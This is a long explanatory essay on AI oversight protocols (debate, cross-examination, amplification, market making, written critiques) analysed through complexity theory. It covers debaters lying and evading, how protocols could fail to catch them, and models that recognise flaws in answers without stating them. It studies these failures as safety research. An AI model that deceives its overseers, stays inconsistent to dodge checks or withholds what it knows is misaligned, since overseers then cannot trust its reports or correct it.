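With cross-examination, a fast program can judge debates on every problem in NEXP. One such problem is whether the tiler can cover a vast square floor without breaking the rules about which designs may lie side by side. Alice says yes, but a complete plan of at least 10^58 tiles is far too long to give to the judge.

Without copies, Bob can ask Alice which designs she would put on two neighbouring squares, but she can name two that match for any pair he picks, even if no complete plan exists. He could try halving the floor and asking for the tiles along the cut, but the cut is at least 10^29 tiles long.

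Bob can question copies of Alice separately, asking one about a square and another about its neighbour. Neither copy knows which other square Bob is asking about, so each has to answer from a plan for the whole floor. If the tiler cannot lay the floor, every plan contains a mismatch, and Bob shows the judge the two answers that conflict. The judge reads two positions, each given by two numbers of up to thirty digits, and checks two designs against the rules. If the tiler can lay the floor, Alice's copies all follow a correct plan and Bob finds no mismatch. The same argument works for a logical formula that is exponentially long but has a short description. The copies' answers commit Alice to a value for every variable. If no assignment satisfies the formula, Bob can show the judge a clause that is false under those values.

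If Alice tries to avoid having a plan by tossing a coin to choose between two designs, the chance that ten copies of her all give the same answer about a square is only 1 in 512. If her copies usually give the same answer, Bob can treat that answer as her plan.

The argument requires Bob to know where the mismatch is and what the copies will say. Barnes and colleagues justify this by making the debaters copies of the same model, so that each knows everything the other knows. A commenter objected that two copies given separate puzzles would each concentrate on their own and learn little about the other's. One reply was that the debaters could share their internal computations as well as their training, effectively making them one model that the judge consults twice. It was uncertain whether any such approach would work.

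Training might also be unstable. A dishonest debater wants to be unpredictable to Bob, who is a copy of her, but predictable to her other copies, who must agree with her. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, where teammates must make the same move but cannot coordinate in secret. They think the game may have no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies that neither side would want to change. The theorem describes optimal play, which training might never settle on.

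### Which came first, the problem or the theorem?

The practical problem came before the NEXP result. Barnes wanted debaters to commit in advance to every claim they would need. She considered making them write the claims down, but dropped the idea because an opponent could ask about too many things. She discussed this with Christiano, who mentioned it to Chelsea Voss. Voss had done a project on a similar mechanism for some complexity class (Barnes didn't remember which), and suggested putting the opponent's question to a version of the debater that didn't know what came later in the debate.

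Complexity theory did contribute to the design of cross-examination. By the early 1990s, theorists had shown that a fast program can decide every problem in NEXP by questioning two provers who cannot communicate. Cross-examination adds competition between the provers, which matters when the judge is a person. But the useful idea was to separate the copies of a debater, and detectives have long questioned suspects in separate rooms without any help from complexity theory. A sceptic could argue that the team would have found the rule without knowing about NEXP.

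Defenders can reply that the formal version specifies which details matter. The copies must not know what happened later, they must answer separately, and the questioner must be able to predict them. A designer who relied on the analogy with detectives might overlook the last requirement. A proof also covers every dishonest strategy in the formal game, including those no human tester would think of. Barnes told Filan that she did not expect strong assurance that a protocol would be safe to use with powerful systems, but hoped for principled arguments that its rules exclude whole classes of strategies.

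The evidence from actual debates is limited. Barnes and colleagues write that cross-examination "also seems to help in practice" and looks promising in several examples. They support this with worked cases, such as the iceberg and the primes, and explain how the honest debater should be able to win them. These cases show that the rule addresses a real failure, but Barnes and colleagues give no win rates with and without it, so we can't tell how often it works. They also do not claim to have reached the 90% target. They call their argument that the method extends to more serious ambiguity "hand-wavy", and think that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat it.

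Later in 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* listed ambiguity among the problems they had changed the rules to fix. Most of their other fixes have nothing to do with reaching a larger complexity class, so a designer who judged changes by that measure would have seen no reason to make them. For example, to stop a dishonest debater from returning to the same question forever, they deduct a small part of a debater's score for choosing where the debate goes next. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is regains these points by exposing it, while a dishonest one keeps losing points searching for a mistake that isn't there. They also replaced the probability of winning with a scoring rule, because otherwise a debater who claims 99.99% certainty when the honest figure is 98% would win 98% of the time.

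The NEXP result mainly affected what the researchers hoped debate could do. Barnes and Christiano explain that it suggested debate could reward the right answer whenever there is an argument for it, possibly an exponentially large one, in which a person can understand each step. They came to see this hope as overly optimistic because it relied on debaters with unlimited computing power. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* also ranks cross-examination above ordinary debate because of the result.

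Theorists still use the idea. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) uses a modified form in which one debater performs a computation and the other picks a single step to be checked. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists bringing counterarguments and cross-examination back into a newer form of debate as an open problem.

### A large commitment in a short debate

In the formal game, Alice's plan consists of what her copies would say about each square, so it doesn't have to be written down. The Earth has only about 10^50 atoms, so no real debater could store 10^58 tiles one by one. She could commit to such a plan only if it followed a pattern that let her work out any tile when asked. Barnes and Christiano had this kind of shortcut in mind when they hoped that AI systems would have "clever representations" of problems that are exponentially large when written out for people.

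A physics debate requires far less. Barnes and colleagues list two meanings of "the iceberg" and three meanings of the displacement it causes, and the displacement may be of water, air or both. That gives at most 18 readings, so five yes-or-no questions could settle which one the debater meant. The problem was that the debater could choose his meaning after seeing which step his opponent attacked. Cross-examination prevents this whether there are 18 readings or 2^18. The NEXP result concerns how the method scales, which a debate about one iceberg cannot test.

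Barnes and colleagues expect ambiguity to get much worse with less familiar concepts. Displacement is relatively easy for a judge to understand, and any protocol that breaks a large question into small pieces will remove the context that made the pieces clear. One lesson of the formal model does apply to a debate of fixed length, which is that debaters have to settle a concept's meaning somewhere else if defining it takes more text than the judge can read. A round of arguments and objections is at most 1,000 characters, or about 170 words, so a concept can exceed the limit without being exponentially large.

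### Questions with one right answer

Barnes and colleagues were fairly confident that debate would work for formal mathematics and mostly wanted to study fuzzier reasoning, but they still wanted questions with exact answers. Ideally, smart judges would often get a question wrong, debaters would reliably get it right, and no simple argument would end the debate at once. Anyone who understood the question also had to see that it had one clearly right answer. They had trouble with a question about the strange behaviour of slinkies, because videos showed what happened but none of the debaters could easily explain why.

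Several other promising questions turned out to be underspecified. While preparing the dishonest case, the team found a reasonable argument for a different answer. They regarded this as a fault in the question, and hoped changing the set-up would usually leave only one correct answer. Barnes and Christiano later added a "question-definer", a person who rules on what the question means without seeing the debate or the answer. They did not want debates about definitions, which they considered mostly a by-product of the experiment.

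These choices were sensible because measuring 90% accuracy requires an answer key. But for many questions that people might want to put to a debate, they disagree about the definitions. A commenter on the 2019 work gives the example "Are viruses alive?", which we can handle by describing the complications instead of asking for a yes or no. The commenter adds that this may not work for questions of value, because someone facing two possible actions still has to choose one, however vague the word "right" may be.

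The team moved from strict truth and falsehood to having the judge decide which of two answers was better, because statements such as "The king of France is bald" are hard to call true or false when France has no king. Barnes points out that this quickly brings in the judge's preferences and ethics. She recalls a team in competitive student debating arguing that the judges ought to favour its answer because doing so would make debating more fun, and so benefit students. She doubts that the rules should forbid such appeals entirely, because debate would then be no use for questions about what someone should do.

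Barnes was also less sure how to determine the meaning of the original question than the meaning of statements made during the debate. Designers could take a copy of the questioner as she was when she wrote the question and ask it what she meant, but she may not have decided. For example, a doctor who asks which of two patients should receive a kidney may not know how she weighs years of life against time on the waiting list until she has to choose.

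Cross-examination tests whether a debater is consistent, which helps find the right answer only if wrong answers lead to contradictions. In the kidney case, one debater could consistently put years of life first and the other fairness, so both would pass and the judge would be no closer to a decision.

The rule might even count against an honest debater. Ten copies of an honest debater with no settled view on what makes a good colleague might give different answers, and her opponent could show the judge the two that conflict most. A commenter raised a similar worry that honest teammates might answer abstruse questions differently. In the physics debates, an honest debater could settle what she meant by "the iceberg" once the question was clear. Those debates could not show whether a judge can tell a liar's contradictions from those of someone who has not made up her mind.

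## The 2020 ranking of oversight proposals and the dispute over what it shows

Debate had already been matched to a complexity class, and cross-examination to a larger one, when the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger extended the comparison to other oversight methods. His *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* lists nine methods, or versions of methods, by the largest class that anyone had proved each could reach. He hoped to learn "how far into the superhuman different systems are able to go", but readers disagreed in the comments about whether such a list could show this.

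### What it means to access a class

Hubinger makes three assumptions, which generalise those of the 2018 theorem:

1. The human overseer, H, can solve every problem in P and nothing harder.
2. The models have unlimited power, and so does the training that produces them.
3. H can consult a model, M, as an oracle during training.

The proofs depend on H having access to M, because H does only a little of the work and M does the rest. One reader doubted that the post assumed this access, but after rereading the proofs and talking to Hubinger, agreed that H could not finish in polynomial time without it.

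Training tries to make a number called the loss as small as possible, and a model is optimal if no other model has a lower loss. A proposal "accesses" a class C if, for every language in C, H has a strategy under which every optimal model correctly answers whether any given string belongs to that language. H may use a different strategy for each language, just as the judge can differ for each problem in the PSPACE theorem. Because every optimal model has to be right, a proposal fails if training could equally well settle on a model that is wrong. According to Hubinger, H would trust the answers if H knew that the model was optimal. H does not have to be able to check them.

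The list needs two more classes. EXP contains the problems that a program can decide in exponential time, and it lies between PSPACE and NEXP. R contains every problem that some program can decide, however much time and memory it takes.

| Proposal | What training rewards | First list | Updated list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation learning | Answering as H would unaided | P | P |
| Debate | Winning in front of H | PSPACE | PSPACE |
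| Imitative amplification | Answering as H would with M's help | PSPACE | EXP |
| Approval-based amplification | Getting a high rating from H, who has M's help | PSPACE | EXP |
| Recursive reward modelling | Getting a high rating from a model that predicts H's ratings | PSPACE | EXP |
| Market making | Predicting H's conclusion while another model tries to shift the prediction | EXP | EXP |
| Debate with cross-examination | Winning in front of H, with separate copies to question | NEXP | NEXP |
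| Imitative amplification with pointers | As above, with messages that can refer to longer texts | R | R |
| Market making with pointers | As above, with messages that can refer to longer texts | R | R |

Imitation learning is at the bottom because a perfect copy of H can do only what H can do.

### One step at a time

In imitative amplification, a model M learns to predict what a human H would answer if H could consult M. An optimal M satisfies M(q) = H(M, q) for every question q, where H(M, q) is H's answer to q with M's help. It behaves like a person who can pass questions to copies of herself, who can pass questions to further copies, and so on. Alignment researchers call this HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", or weak HCH if the copies can exchange only ordinary text.

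To prove that weak HCH accesses PSPACE, Hubinger starts with a program that decides the language. When H receives a question, H writes down the program's initial memory and asks M how the run will end. When H receives a snapshot of the memory, H carries out one step of the program. If the program stops, H reports its answer, which passes back along the chain of questions. Otherwise, H asks M about the new snapshot. A run of 2^100 steps needs a chain of about 2^100 questions, but H carries out only one step at a time. H must be able to write out each snapshot, so the proof covers only programs that use a polynomial amount of memory.

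Hubinger's follow-up post from July 2020, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, avoids writing out the program's memory. The memory can be laid out as a spreadsheet, with each row recording its contents after one step. A program that runs for 10^30 steps could fill a row with 10^30 cells, far too many to copy, but H can ask M about a single cell because its address is only two numbers of at most 31 digits. Each cell depends on a few cells in the row above, so H asks M about those and works out the answer. To settle the original question, H asks for the program's state in a row so far down that the program must have stopped. M is assumed to be optimal, so H needs only two or three answers at a time and nobody has to fill in the spreadsheet.

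The same proof covers approval-based amplification and recursive reward modelling. With M's help, H works out an answer, then rates M's answer by how close it is to H's own. M gets the highest rating by giving H's answer, so both methods become imitation. This removes the main practical reason for using ratings, which is that people can often judge work they could not produce. For example, a traveller may know which of two itineraries she prefers without being able to write either.

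### Why three proposals moved

The three proposals rose from PSPACE to EXP without any change to how they work. Hubinger had used the cell-by-cell method for market making in his first post, but he was not sure that it would work for the other proposals, so he published weaker proofs for them. A commenter sketched a similar argument for EXP, and Hubinger replied that he was preparing one for publication. Anyone who had preferred market making to amplification because of the first list would have been relying on the order in which he finished his proofs.

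Jan Leike and colleagues, who proposed recursive reward modelling in 2018, proved that it accesses NP. Hubinger raised this to PSPACE and then to EXP. He warns that all his results are lower bounds, so a proposal may be stronger than its place in the ranking suggests. For plain debate, however, PSPACE is also the upper limit, because a program can search a debate of polynomial length as it would search a board game. The ranking therefore compares debate's exact strength with what people have proved so far about the other proposals.

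Even the order of the classes is partly conjecture. Nobody has proved that EXP is larger than PSPACE, so the three proposals might turn out to rank equally, although few theorists expect this.

### Pointers

The entries under R depend on pointers. A pointer is a short reference to a text, like a link on a web page, and the text can be any length and contain more pointers. H can pass M a pointer to the program's memory instead of a copy, then read only the few symbols needed for the next step. Hubinger stores the memory as two chains of symbols, running left and right from where the program is working, so a step takes no longer when the memory grows. This removes the limit on memory, so amplification can follow any program that eventually stops. This method cannot go further because, when a program runs forever, a model that answers "yes" at every step is as consistent as one that answers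 "no".

A commenter added the condition that nobody can tamper with the text behind a pointer. Somebody also has to store that text, and R includes problems that no program can solve without more memory than any physical object could hold. The office equivalent would be a one-page summary of Eve's application with links to her references. An employer would find this useful, but it's an ordinary way to organise a file and requires no knowledge of R.

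Pointers also don't supply a missing definition of the right answer. In the amplification proofs, H runs a program that already decides the language, so the program determines which answers are right and M contributes only time and memory. Nobody has such a program for choosing whom to interview.

Training would still have a target for a question like that, because the loss compares M's answer with H's and doesn't involve a language. If a doctor must decide which of two patients should receive a kidney, an optimal M would give the answer she would reach with M's help. But "access" is undefined here, since there is no language l for M(x) to agree with, and the proofs give no reason to think that her assisted answer is better than her first thought.

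Market making depends on H ignoring most of what it hears. M predicts what H will conclude after hearing an argument from a second model, and training rewards the second model for changing M's prediction. In Hubinger's proofs, H listens only to arguments in a few prescribed forms that it can check, such as a statement that one step of the program leads to "accept". A person choosing a holiday cannot limit herself like this. A vivid story about a shark might put her off Bali more than any fact she could check, and a good prediction of her conclusion would have to account for the story's effect.

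### Three arguments from the comments

Readers of the post raised three arguments against taking the classes at face value:

1. Nobody can build a machine that solves problems outside P. At equilibrium, meaning once training has reached an optimum, proposals such as debate and amplification would solve such problems. So nobody can build a machine that behaves as these proposals do at equilibrium. The existing arguments for their safety concern behaviour at equilibrium, and therefore do not establish the safety of anything we could train.

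2. Complexity theory describes inputs that grow without limit, whereas people and AI systems are finite. Sorting is in P, but nobody can sort 3^^^3 values. (This is a number in arrow notation, equal to a tower of about 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below.) The formal model is so unlike a real AI system that any connection between them needs careful explanation.

3. P is a poor description of what people can do. They cannot multiply a trillion numbers, but they can solve any satisfiability problem with fewer than ten clauses, which means finding whether some choice of "true" and "false" for the variables makes every clause of a formula true. The general problem is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in NP.

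### Does the limit lie at P?

The argument about machines that nobody can build led to a long exchange. A defender of the analogies replied that P stands for whatever the human judge can do. On that reading, the opening premise becomes "nobody can build a machine that solves problems H cannot solve", which is much less plausible. The critic answered that P seemed to be meant literally in the post, since the tasks H performs in its proofs are not typical work for a person.

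The defender, who finds the analogies useful, then pointed out a problem with the literal reading. The post assumes that people can solve everything in P. If machines can solve nothing outside P, then no machine can solve a problem that people can't, so at least one of these premises must be wrong. The defender rejected the premise about people, citing the comparison between the small satisfiability problems and the trillion numbers. The critic replied that this premise was the post's, adopted for the sake of analysis.

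Another commenter objected that the critic's computer could solve problems outside P given enough time. The critic had meant "can in practice", and joked that a laptop is strictly a finite-state machine. Both remarks suggest that P doesn't mark the limit of what computers can solve. Formally, solving a problem means giving the right answer for inputs of every length, which no physical device can do even for sorting. If only inputs of practical size count, computers do solve some problems outside P, since an exponential algorithm, such as one taking 2^(n/100) steps, can be fast at those sizes.

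Showing that a proposal can access EXP also doesn't show that its equilibria are impossible to build. To access EXP, a proposal needs a suitable strategy for each problem in EXP, but the person using it follows one particular strategy. For example, if she uses amplification to find the best of a thousand holidays by repeated comparison, an optimal model for that strategy has to pick the top item from a list, which is well within P.

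The critic's conclusion still holds without any premise about P. The theorems concern models that are exactly optimal, and no trained model will be. Being almost optimal is not enough. In the chain of 2^100 snapshots, suppose the program ends in "yes", but M answers "no" for every snapshot in the first half of the run and "yes" for every snapshot in the second. M then agrees with H at every link except the one where its answers change. Training would almost never sample that link, so M would look nearly perfect while giving the wrong answer to the original question.

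Hubinger agreed with the critic that arguments about equilibrium need not carry over to real models, but he did not think this was necessarily bad news for the proposals, because researchers could look for guarantees that hold away from equilibrium. The critic had also suggested that a scheme's ability to solve a very large class might be bad news. This has some merit, since a proof that relies on the strategy for EXP relies on a model that is even harder to approximate. The critic's argument originally depended on the unproved assumption that PSPACE is larger than P. The follow-up post ranked amplification higher, at EXP, which made the objection to it slightly stronger because theorists have proved that EXP is larger than P.

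### Superhuman work inside P

The argument about growing inputs succeeds against Hubinger's original purpose, which was to measure how far beyond people a system can go. The commenter who made it imagines that nobody has found a good way to estimate the aerodynamic efficiency of a wind turbine design. A general AI system then invents a new algorithm for solving the equations and runs it. No person had managed this, but the problem was in P all along and people just hadn't written the program. The system's place on a scale from P to R doesn't help the engineers decide whether to trust the estimate.

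Much of what people want from AI systems may be difficult because it requires understanding. A summary of a hundred-page report, for example, has a fixed length and a deadline, and the hard part is understanding the report. Hubinger's assumptions rule out this kind of difficulty because, under them, H can reliably solve any problem in P, even if that takes a polynomial-time method no one has discovered.

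The commenter allowed that someone might do the mathematics in the hope of an insight, and did not claim that the proofs were worthless. Hubinger was also modest about his results in the comments, calling them "something like analogies" that help us understand how powerful the proposals are in theory.

### The proof as an illustration

The defender valued the analogies because they show how a scheme could outperform a person. In the debate theorem, the debaters narrow a large disagreement until the judge can settle it. People give the same reason for expecting debate to reward honesty in practice. The defender found Hubinger's proofs less convincing because they simulate Turing machines, simple formal models of a computer, and nobody expects real overseers to work that way. Hubinger explains that he is not a complexity theorist and used Turing machines because he was unsure of his grasp of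 the standard problems for each class. He suspects many of his proofs are uglier than necessary.

For PSPACE, a more natural proof is easy to find. To learn whether the first player can force a win in a game with a cap on the number of moves, H lists the positions that could follow the next move and asks M who wins from each. The first player can force a win if at least one of these positions is a win for them on their own turn, or if all of them are on the opponent's turn. H splits a question into questions about shorter games, much as a manager using amplification might split a decision into parts. The Turing machine proof and the game proof both put amplification in PSPACE, but only the game proof illustrates how a person might use it, which a designer can't learn from the name of the class alone.

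The pattern of quantifiers can be informative even when nobody is measuring growth. In a separate discussion, a commenter applied the debate analogies to cryptography. A researcher who finds a flaw in a cipher can show it to everyone, which corresponds to NP. Nobody can show as simply that a cipher has no flaws, so cryptographers rely on many clever people having tried and failed to break it. Designing a fast cipher with no flaws has the form ∃∀, like a debate with two statements, and governments sponsor contests for this in which the whole field takes part. Proving that every faster cipher must have a flaw has the form ∀∃, and cryptographers leave such questions unsolved.

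This account is more useful for showing who has to convince whom than for measuring difficulty. One of the 2018 debate paper's co-authors replied that problems in NP are not obviously easier than those with two quantifiers, because both classes contain problems that we cannot solve. In either case, we depend on extra structure in the particular problem.

### The comparison with convergence proofs

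A commenter summarising the post for a newsletter defended the theorems as a sanity check, but accepted that they would not apply directly, since trained models will not be optimal and people cannot solve arbitrary problems in P. The commenter compared them to proofs in deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error. Researchers can prove that some learning algorithms would converge on the best possible behaviour given unlimited model capacity, computing power and data. No real system has these, but the commenter had much more faith in an algorithm that began with such a proof and was then modified based on experiments.

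A check like this is most informative when a proposal fails it. If perfect training would still leave M no better than H, as in imitation learning, then better engineering will not make M exceed the person it copies, which is a sound reason to look for another method. The other eight proposals on the list all pass, assuming that PSPACE is larger than P, and their ranking is little help in choosing which one to build.

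The comparison also relies on the experiments that follow the proof. Researchers who modify a learning algorithm for a video game can check whether the score goes up, and those who modify an oversight method can run a similar check on physics problems whose answers they know. The convergence proof is a reasonable model for how theory could help with such questions. But contested questions such as the kidney decision have no answer key, so researchers can't test a change to the method this way.

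### An experiment with written critiques

Two years after Hubinger's post, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) cited the analogy between oversight and complexity theory as one justification for training models to criticise answers and so help human evaluators. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, they start by assuming that a person can evaluate a criticism more easily than the answer itself. For example, verifying a bug in a program is easier than finding one. In the notation of the debate theorem, an answer a is flawed if ∃c. H(q, a, c), where c is a critique that the judge accepts. This has the form of an NP problem.

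The main task was to summarise one aspect of a passage. In one example, a model described the setting of a story as a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the story took place in a video game. People given model-written critiques found about 50% more flaws in summaries than people working alone. Human writers had deliberately put misleading flaws in other summaries, and people with critiques found those flaws 50% more often. The planted flaws gave the experimenters a partial answer key for a task that otherwise depends on judgement.

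The result supports the mechanism in the analogy, since people could use criticisms they had not thought of themselves. Rankings of proposals contributed little to it. A single critique reaches only NP, below everything on Hubinger's list except imitation, and Saunders and colleagues chose it as a simple form of assistance suited to catching misleading answers. The bug example alone would have been enough reason to try it.

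The experiment also revealed a problem that the formal model excludes, because a debater with unlimited computing power can always produce a critique if one exists. Saunders and colleagues compared how well their models could tell good answers from bad ones with how well they could explain what was wrong. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but the researchers found no clear trend of the models' ability to explain flaws catching up with their ability to recognize bad answers. A model may therefore have relevant knowledge about a flaw that it does not state, and the judge would never hear of it.

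The NP formula fits some of Saunders and colleagues' tasks better than others. In one artificial task, a model assigned "true" or "false" to the variables of a logical formula, and a critique had to name a clause that those values made false. One such clause proves the answer wrong. But a summary always leaves something out, and a reader may accept a criticism of it and still think it the best summary available. The researchers made their models write a critique even when an answer was perfect, and used separate scores to estimate whether the answer had a flaw and whether the critique was helpful. An employer who agreed with every criticism of Eve's application would still have to decide whether they matter enough to turn her down.

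## Treating the human judge as an oracle

In most of the theorems so far, the judge is a program, which a theorist can read line by line. When the judge is a person, such as an employer deciding whether to interview Eve, we can ask for an answer but can't write down the procedure that produced it. Theorists therefore model the human judge as an oracle.

In 2025 Irving, then chief scientist at AISI, and Simon Marshall turned this into a rule for designers. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) quotes it as "in order to be relevant to AI safety, an interactive proof result must relativize". In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak verifier. The rule is the most developed version of the reply that complexity theory can guide design, because it gives designers a test to apply before they build anything.

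The test matters because of IP = PSPACE, a 1990 theorem showing that a single prover can convince a fast program, the verifier, of the answer to any problem in PSPACE. Debate reaches the same class with two provers, so the second one seems unnecessary. The theorem also doesn't require the prover to be honest, since the verifier catches a liar with high probability. If Irving's rule is right, the theorem doesn't help when the judge is a person.

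### How one prover convinces a program

For example, suppose a prover has to tell a verifier how many of the four ways of setting x and y to 0 (false) or 1 (true) make "x or y" true. The answer is three, but the prover claims four. The verifier could try all four settings here, but with a hundred variables there would be 2^100.

Instead, the verifier rewrites "x or y" as the polynomial x + y − xy, which equals 1 when the statement is true and 0 when it is false. Both parties do their arithmetic with the numbers 0 to 100, starting again from 0 after 100. Mathematicians call such a system a finite field. The exchange then goes as follows:

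1. The verifier asks for the count as a formula in x alone. The true formula is x + 1, which gives 1 when x is 0 and 2 when x is 1. These add up to three, so a prover who claims four has to send something else, such as 2x + 1, which gives 1 and 3.
2. The verifier picks a random value for x, say 37. The prover's formula gives 75.
3. The verifier puts x = 37 into the original polynomial and adds the results for y = 0 and y = 1. They are 37 and 1, which makes 38, so the prover lied.

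Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the verifier misses this kind of lie for at most one of the 101 values it might pick. A larger field makes the chance of missing it as small as we like. With more variables, the verifier replaces them with random numbers one at a time and evaluates the original polynomial only once, at the end. The proof for PSPACE treats "there exists" and "for all" in a similar way, with extra steps to keep the polynomials simple.

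### A holiday with a warmth of 37

Suppose we replace the formula with a traveller. Now x records whether a destination is warm, y records whether it is cheap, and she accepts or rejects each combination. The prover claims that she would accept all four. To test this, the verifier needs her opinion of a destination where x is 37. Here 37 is an element of a finite field and has no meaning outside the arithmetic, so she has no answer to give. If she invented one, it would be unlikely to fit her other answers.

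The missing value exists in a sense, because her answers about the four real combinations determine a polynomial, and anyone who knew all four could calculate its value at 37. But with a hundred yes-or-no features there are 2^100 possible destinations, and the value generally depends on her opinion of every one. A verifier given a short formula avoids this work because it can inspect the formula's structure.

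Complexity theorists knew about this failure before they had the theorem. In 1988 Lance Fortnow and Michael Sipser constructed an oracle with which single-prover proofs fall short of PSPACE. Others then showed that a random oracle, whose answers are fixed in advance by coin tosses, almost certainly has the same effect. At the time, some theorists took random oracles as a guide to how classes compare when there is no oracle. *The Relativized Relationship between Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems, IP and PSPACE* (Russell and Sundaram, 1993) calls the discovery that IP equals PSPACE a "particularly crippling blow" to that idea. So a failure with an oracle is poor evidence about programs. Irving's rule instead uses the oracle to describe the judge.

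### Why competition survives

Debate avoids the problem because the debaters only ask the judge real questions. The proof that debate reaches PSPACE uses the judge's verdict but not how she reached it, so the judge can be a black box rather than a program. Russell and Sundaram's 1993 proof, which reads only "By simulation", shows that a debate the verifier can read in full reaches exactly PSPACE relative to every oracle.

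The same paper shows that if the second debater speaks at random, the debate is no more powerful than a single prover, whatever the oracle, so designers need a skilled opponent. An oracle can also rule out a shortcut. Without one, the debaters can encode a debate so that the verifier needs to read only a constant number of bits. With a random oracle, the verifier almost certainly fails if it may read only n^k bits of the debate, for any fixed k. Russell and Sundaram construct a case where the decisive query is longer than the part the verifier reads. So even if a human judge can skip most of a debate, she has to read the question she is supposed to answer.

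Irving extends the comparison to NEXP and to a larger class, RE. A problem is in RE if some program eventually confirms every "yes" answer, even if it runs forever when the answer is "no".

| Class | What is needed if the judge is a program | What is needed if the judge is an oracle |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | One prover | Two competing provers |
| NEXP | Two provers who cannot communicate, even if they want to collude | Two competing provers, with separate copies of each to question |
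| RE | Two such provers who share entangled quantum particles | Two competing provers with pointers to a memory of any size |

Irving doesn't take the last row seriously as a plan. In every row, replacing the program with an oracle means relying on competition, which is a much stronger assumption than the single-prover theorem needs. Chen and colleagues point out that debate works only if the two systems have a reason to compete, their abilities are equal, and one of them tells the truth. The rule is therefore no evidence that debate will work with people, but it does give a reason not to expect the same guarantee from one system under weaker assumptions.

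Chen and colleagues write that the search for results that relativise led researchers to debate. Irving remembers it differently in a 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving*. He was trying to improve amplification, which might need a very deep tree of sub-questions, and adding an opponent made the tree shallower. On his account, the requirement that results relativise explains a choice he had already made for another reason. That requirement had more influence on later theory. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) starts from the fact that the main theorems about interactive proofs are false when a procedure can consult a black box, and restores efficient checking by making the provers compete.

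### Irving's limits on the rule

Irving calls the rule a heuristic, partly because he has not defined exactly what counts as a non-relativising result. He would welcome an exception, since non-relativising methods are often more powerful. He also restricts the rule to judges who resemble people. If a program can check the answer, as with a formal mathematical proof, designers can still use the algebra.

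Developers often use an intermediate kind of judge, a model trained to predict human judgements. Such a model is a program, so in principle a prover could use algebra to show what it would output. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that these models learn from a limited number of samples and are likely to be flawed. The proof would establish how the model rates a holiday, but the traveller might still disagree with that rating.

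Passing the test is also necessary but not sufficient. An oracle shared by everyone represents human intuition and its limits, but not the limits of an AI system's intuition. A system may have a reliable intuition that it cannot break down into steps a person could judge, or it may have no intuition about a question that arises during the debate. A blog post about the same line of research, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, adds a second oracle for the debaters to represent these limits.

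### When the judging process defines the right answer

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a task as a set of instructions in ordinary language, M, that can call on human judgement, O. In their example, a researcher wants to review the evidence on whether caffeine improves learning in college students. An AI system following M finds the studies, drops any with clear methodological flaws, keeps only randomised trials that measure final exam results after at least six weeks, and combines their results statistically. Whether a flaw is clear is a matter of judgement, so the system refers that question to O. It records every step, and a second system can point to one step as wrong, which people then check.

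In symbols, a question x belongs to the language L exactly when M^O(x) = 1, meaning that the instructions end in "yes" when O supplies the judgements. Nobody has to define a clear flaw. This improves on asking the traveller to write out her criteria as a program, but it changes what the theorem is about, because the right answer is now whatever M and O produce together. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this, writing of drafting laws and contracts that "correctness is defined by human judgement". *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* sets the standard for good supervision as the incentives that training would create with unlimited queries to O. Removing the limit on queries does not improve the quality of each judgement.

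A theorem that relativises holds for every oracle, including one that represents poor judgement. Suppose the person who screens the caffeine studies rejects any whose lead author has a surname beginning with K. She is perfectly consistent, so the theorem applies, and a debate between ideal players will find the conclusion of a review that excludes those studies. Irving's rule requires this generality, so the theorem cannot be used to tell good judgement from bad. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which outlines how a developer might argue that a system is safe, lists "good human input" as a separate requirement alongside debate.

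How much this matters depends on why a question has no answer key. The oracle model fits best when there is a right answer that nobody can check unaided. For a proof of several thousand pages, M could be an instruction to check that each line follows from earlier ones. If people judge single lines correctly, M^O gives the mathematically correct answer, and with debate they need to judge only one line.

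The caffeine question also has a right answer, but M^O could miss it. If journals had published the studies that favoured caffeine and rejected the rest, every published study might pass inspection and the review would still be wrong. The debaters can show that the system followed M, but this doesn't help if M is a poor method. In another version of the protocol, one AI system proposes the instructions and argues for them, and the other can dispute a step of that argument. That could expose the problem with the journals, but only if the people judging the step recognise it as a problem.

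Vague criteria are harder to represent because people may disagree about whether a flaw is clear. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore also allow a stochastic oracle, whose answers vary at random from one query to the next. A system must estimate how likely a person is to see a clear flaw in a study. Suppose it estimates three-quarters. If its opponent objects, human raters look at the study, and the system wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to that estimate. If nobody objects, a random draw weighted by the estimate decides the oracle's answer, so M drops the study in three runs out of four.

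The vagueness can then return in the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues require M to output "yes" in more than two-thirds of runs when the answer is yes, and in fewer than one-third when it is no. If the review favours caffeine in half its runs, M fails this requirement and the theorem does not apply. A traveller torn between Alaska and Bali could be in the same position. The model allows vague steps if they lead to a clear result, but it excludes questions that are borderline overall.

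When values are contested, treating the judge as an oracle presupposes what people disagree about. If two patients need one kidney, M could be the single query "Who should receive it?" If O is one doctor, the right answer is whatever she says. If O is a random doctor from a panel that splits 60 to 40 in favour of the younger patient, a debater should report 60%. A hospital might find that prediction useful. But to turn it into a decision, the hospital has to choose between a majority vote, a weighted draw and further discussion, and decide whether patients belong on the panel. People dispute which of these choices are fair, and the theorem assumes they have already been made.

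### A single prover for procedures that tolerate errors

Chen and colleagues accept that results should relativise and ask whether this always requires two systems. Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan had proved in 2025 that no single-prover method works for every procedure that consults an oracle. For example, suppose a system puts 10,000 yes-or-no questions to people and reports whether the number of "yes" answers is even. One false answer reverses the result, so a verifier working alone with the system would have to check all 10,000. In a debate, Bob would point to the false answer.

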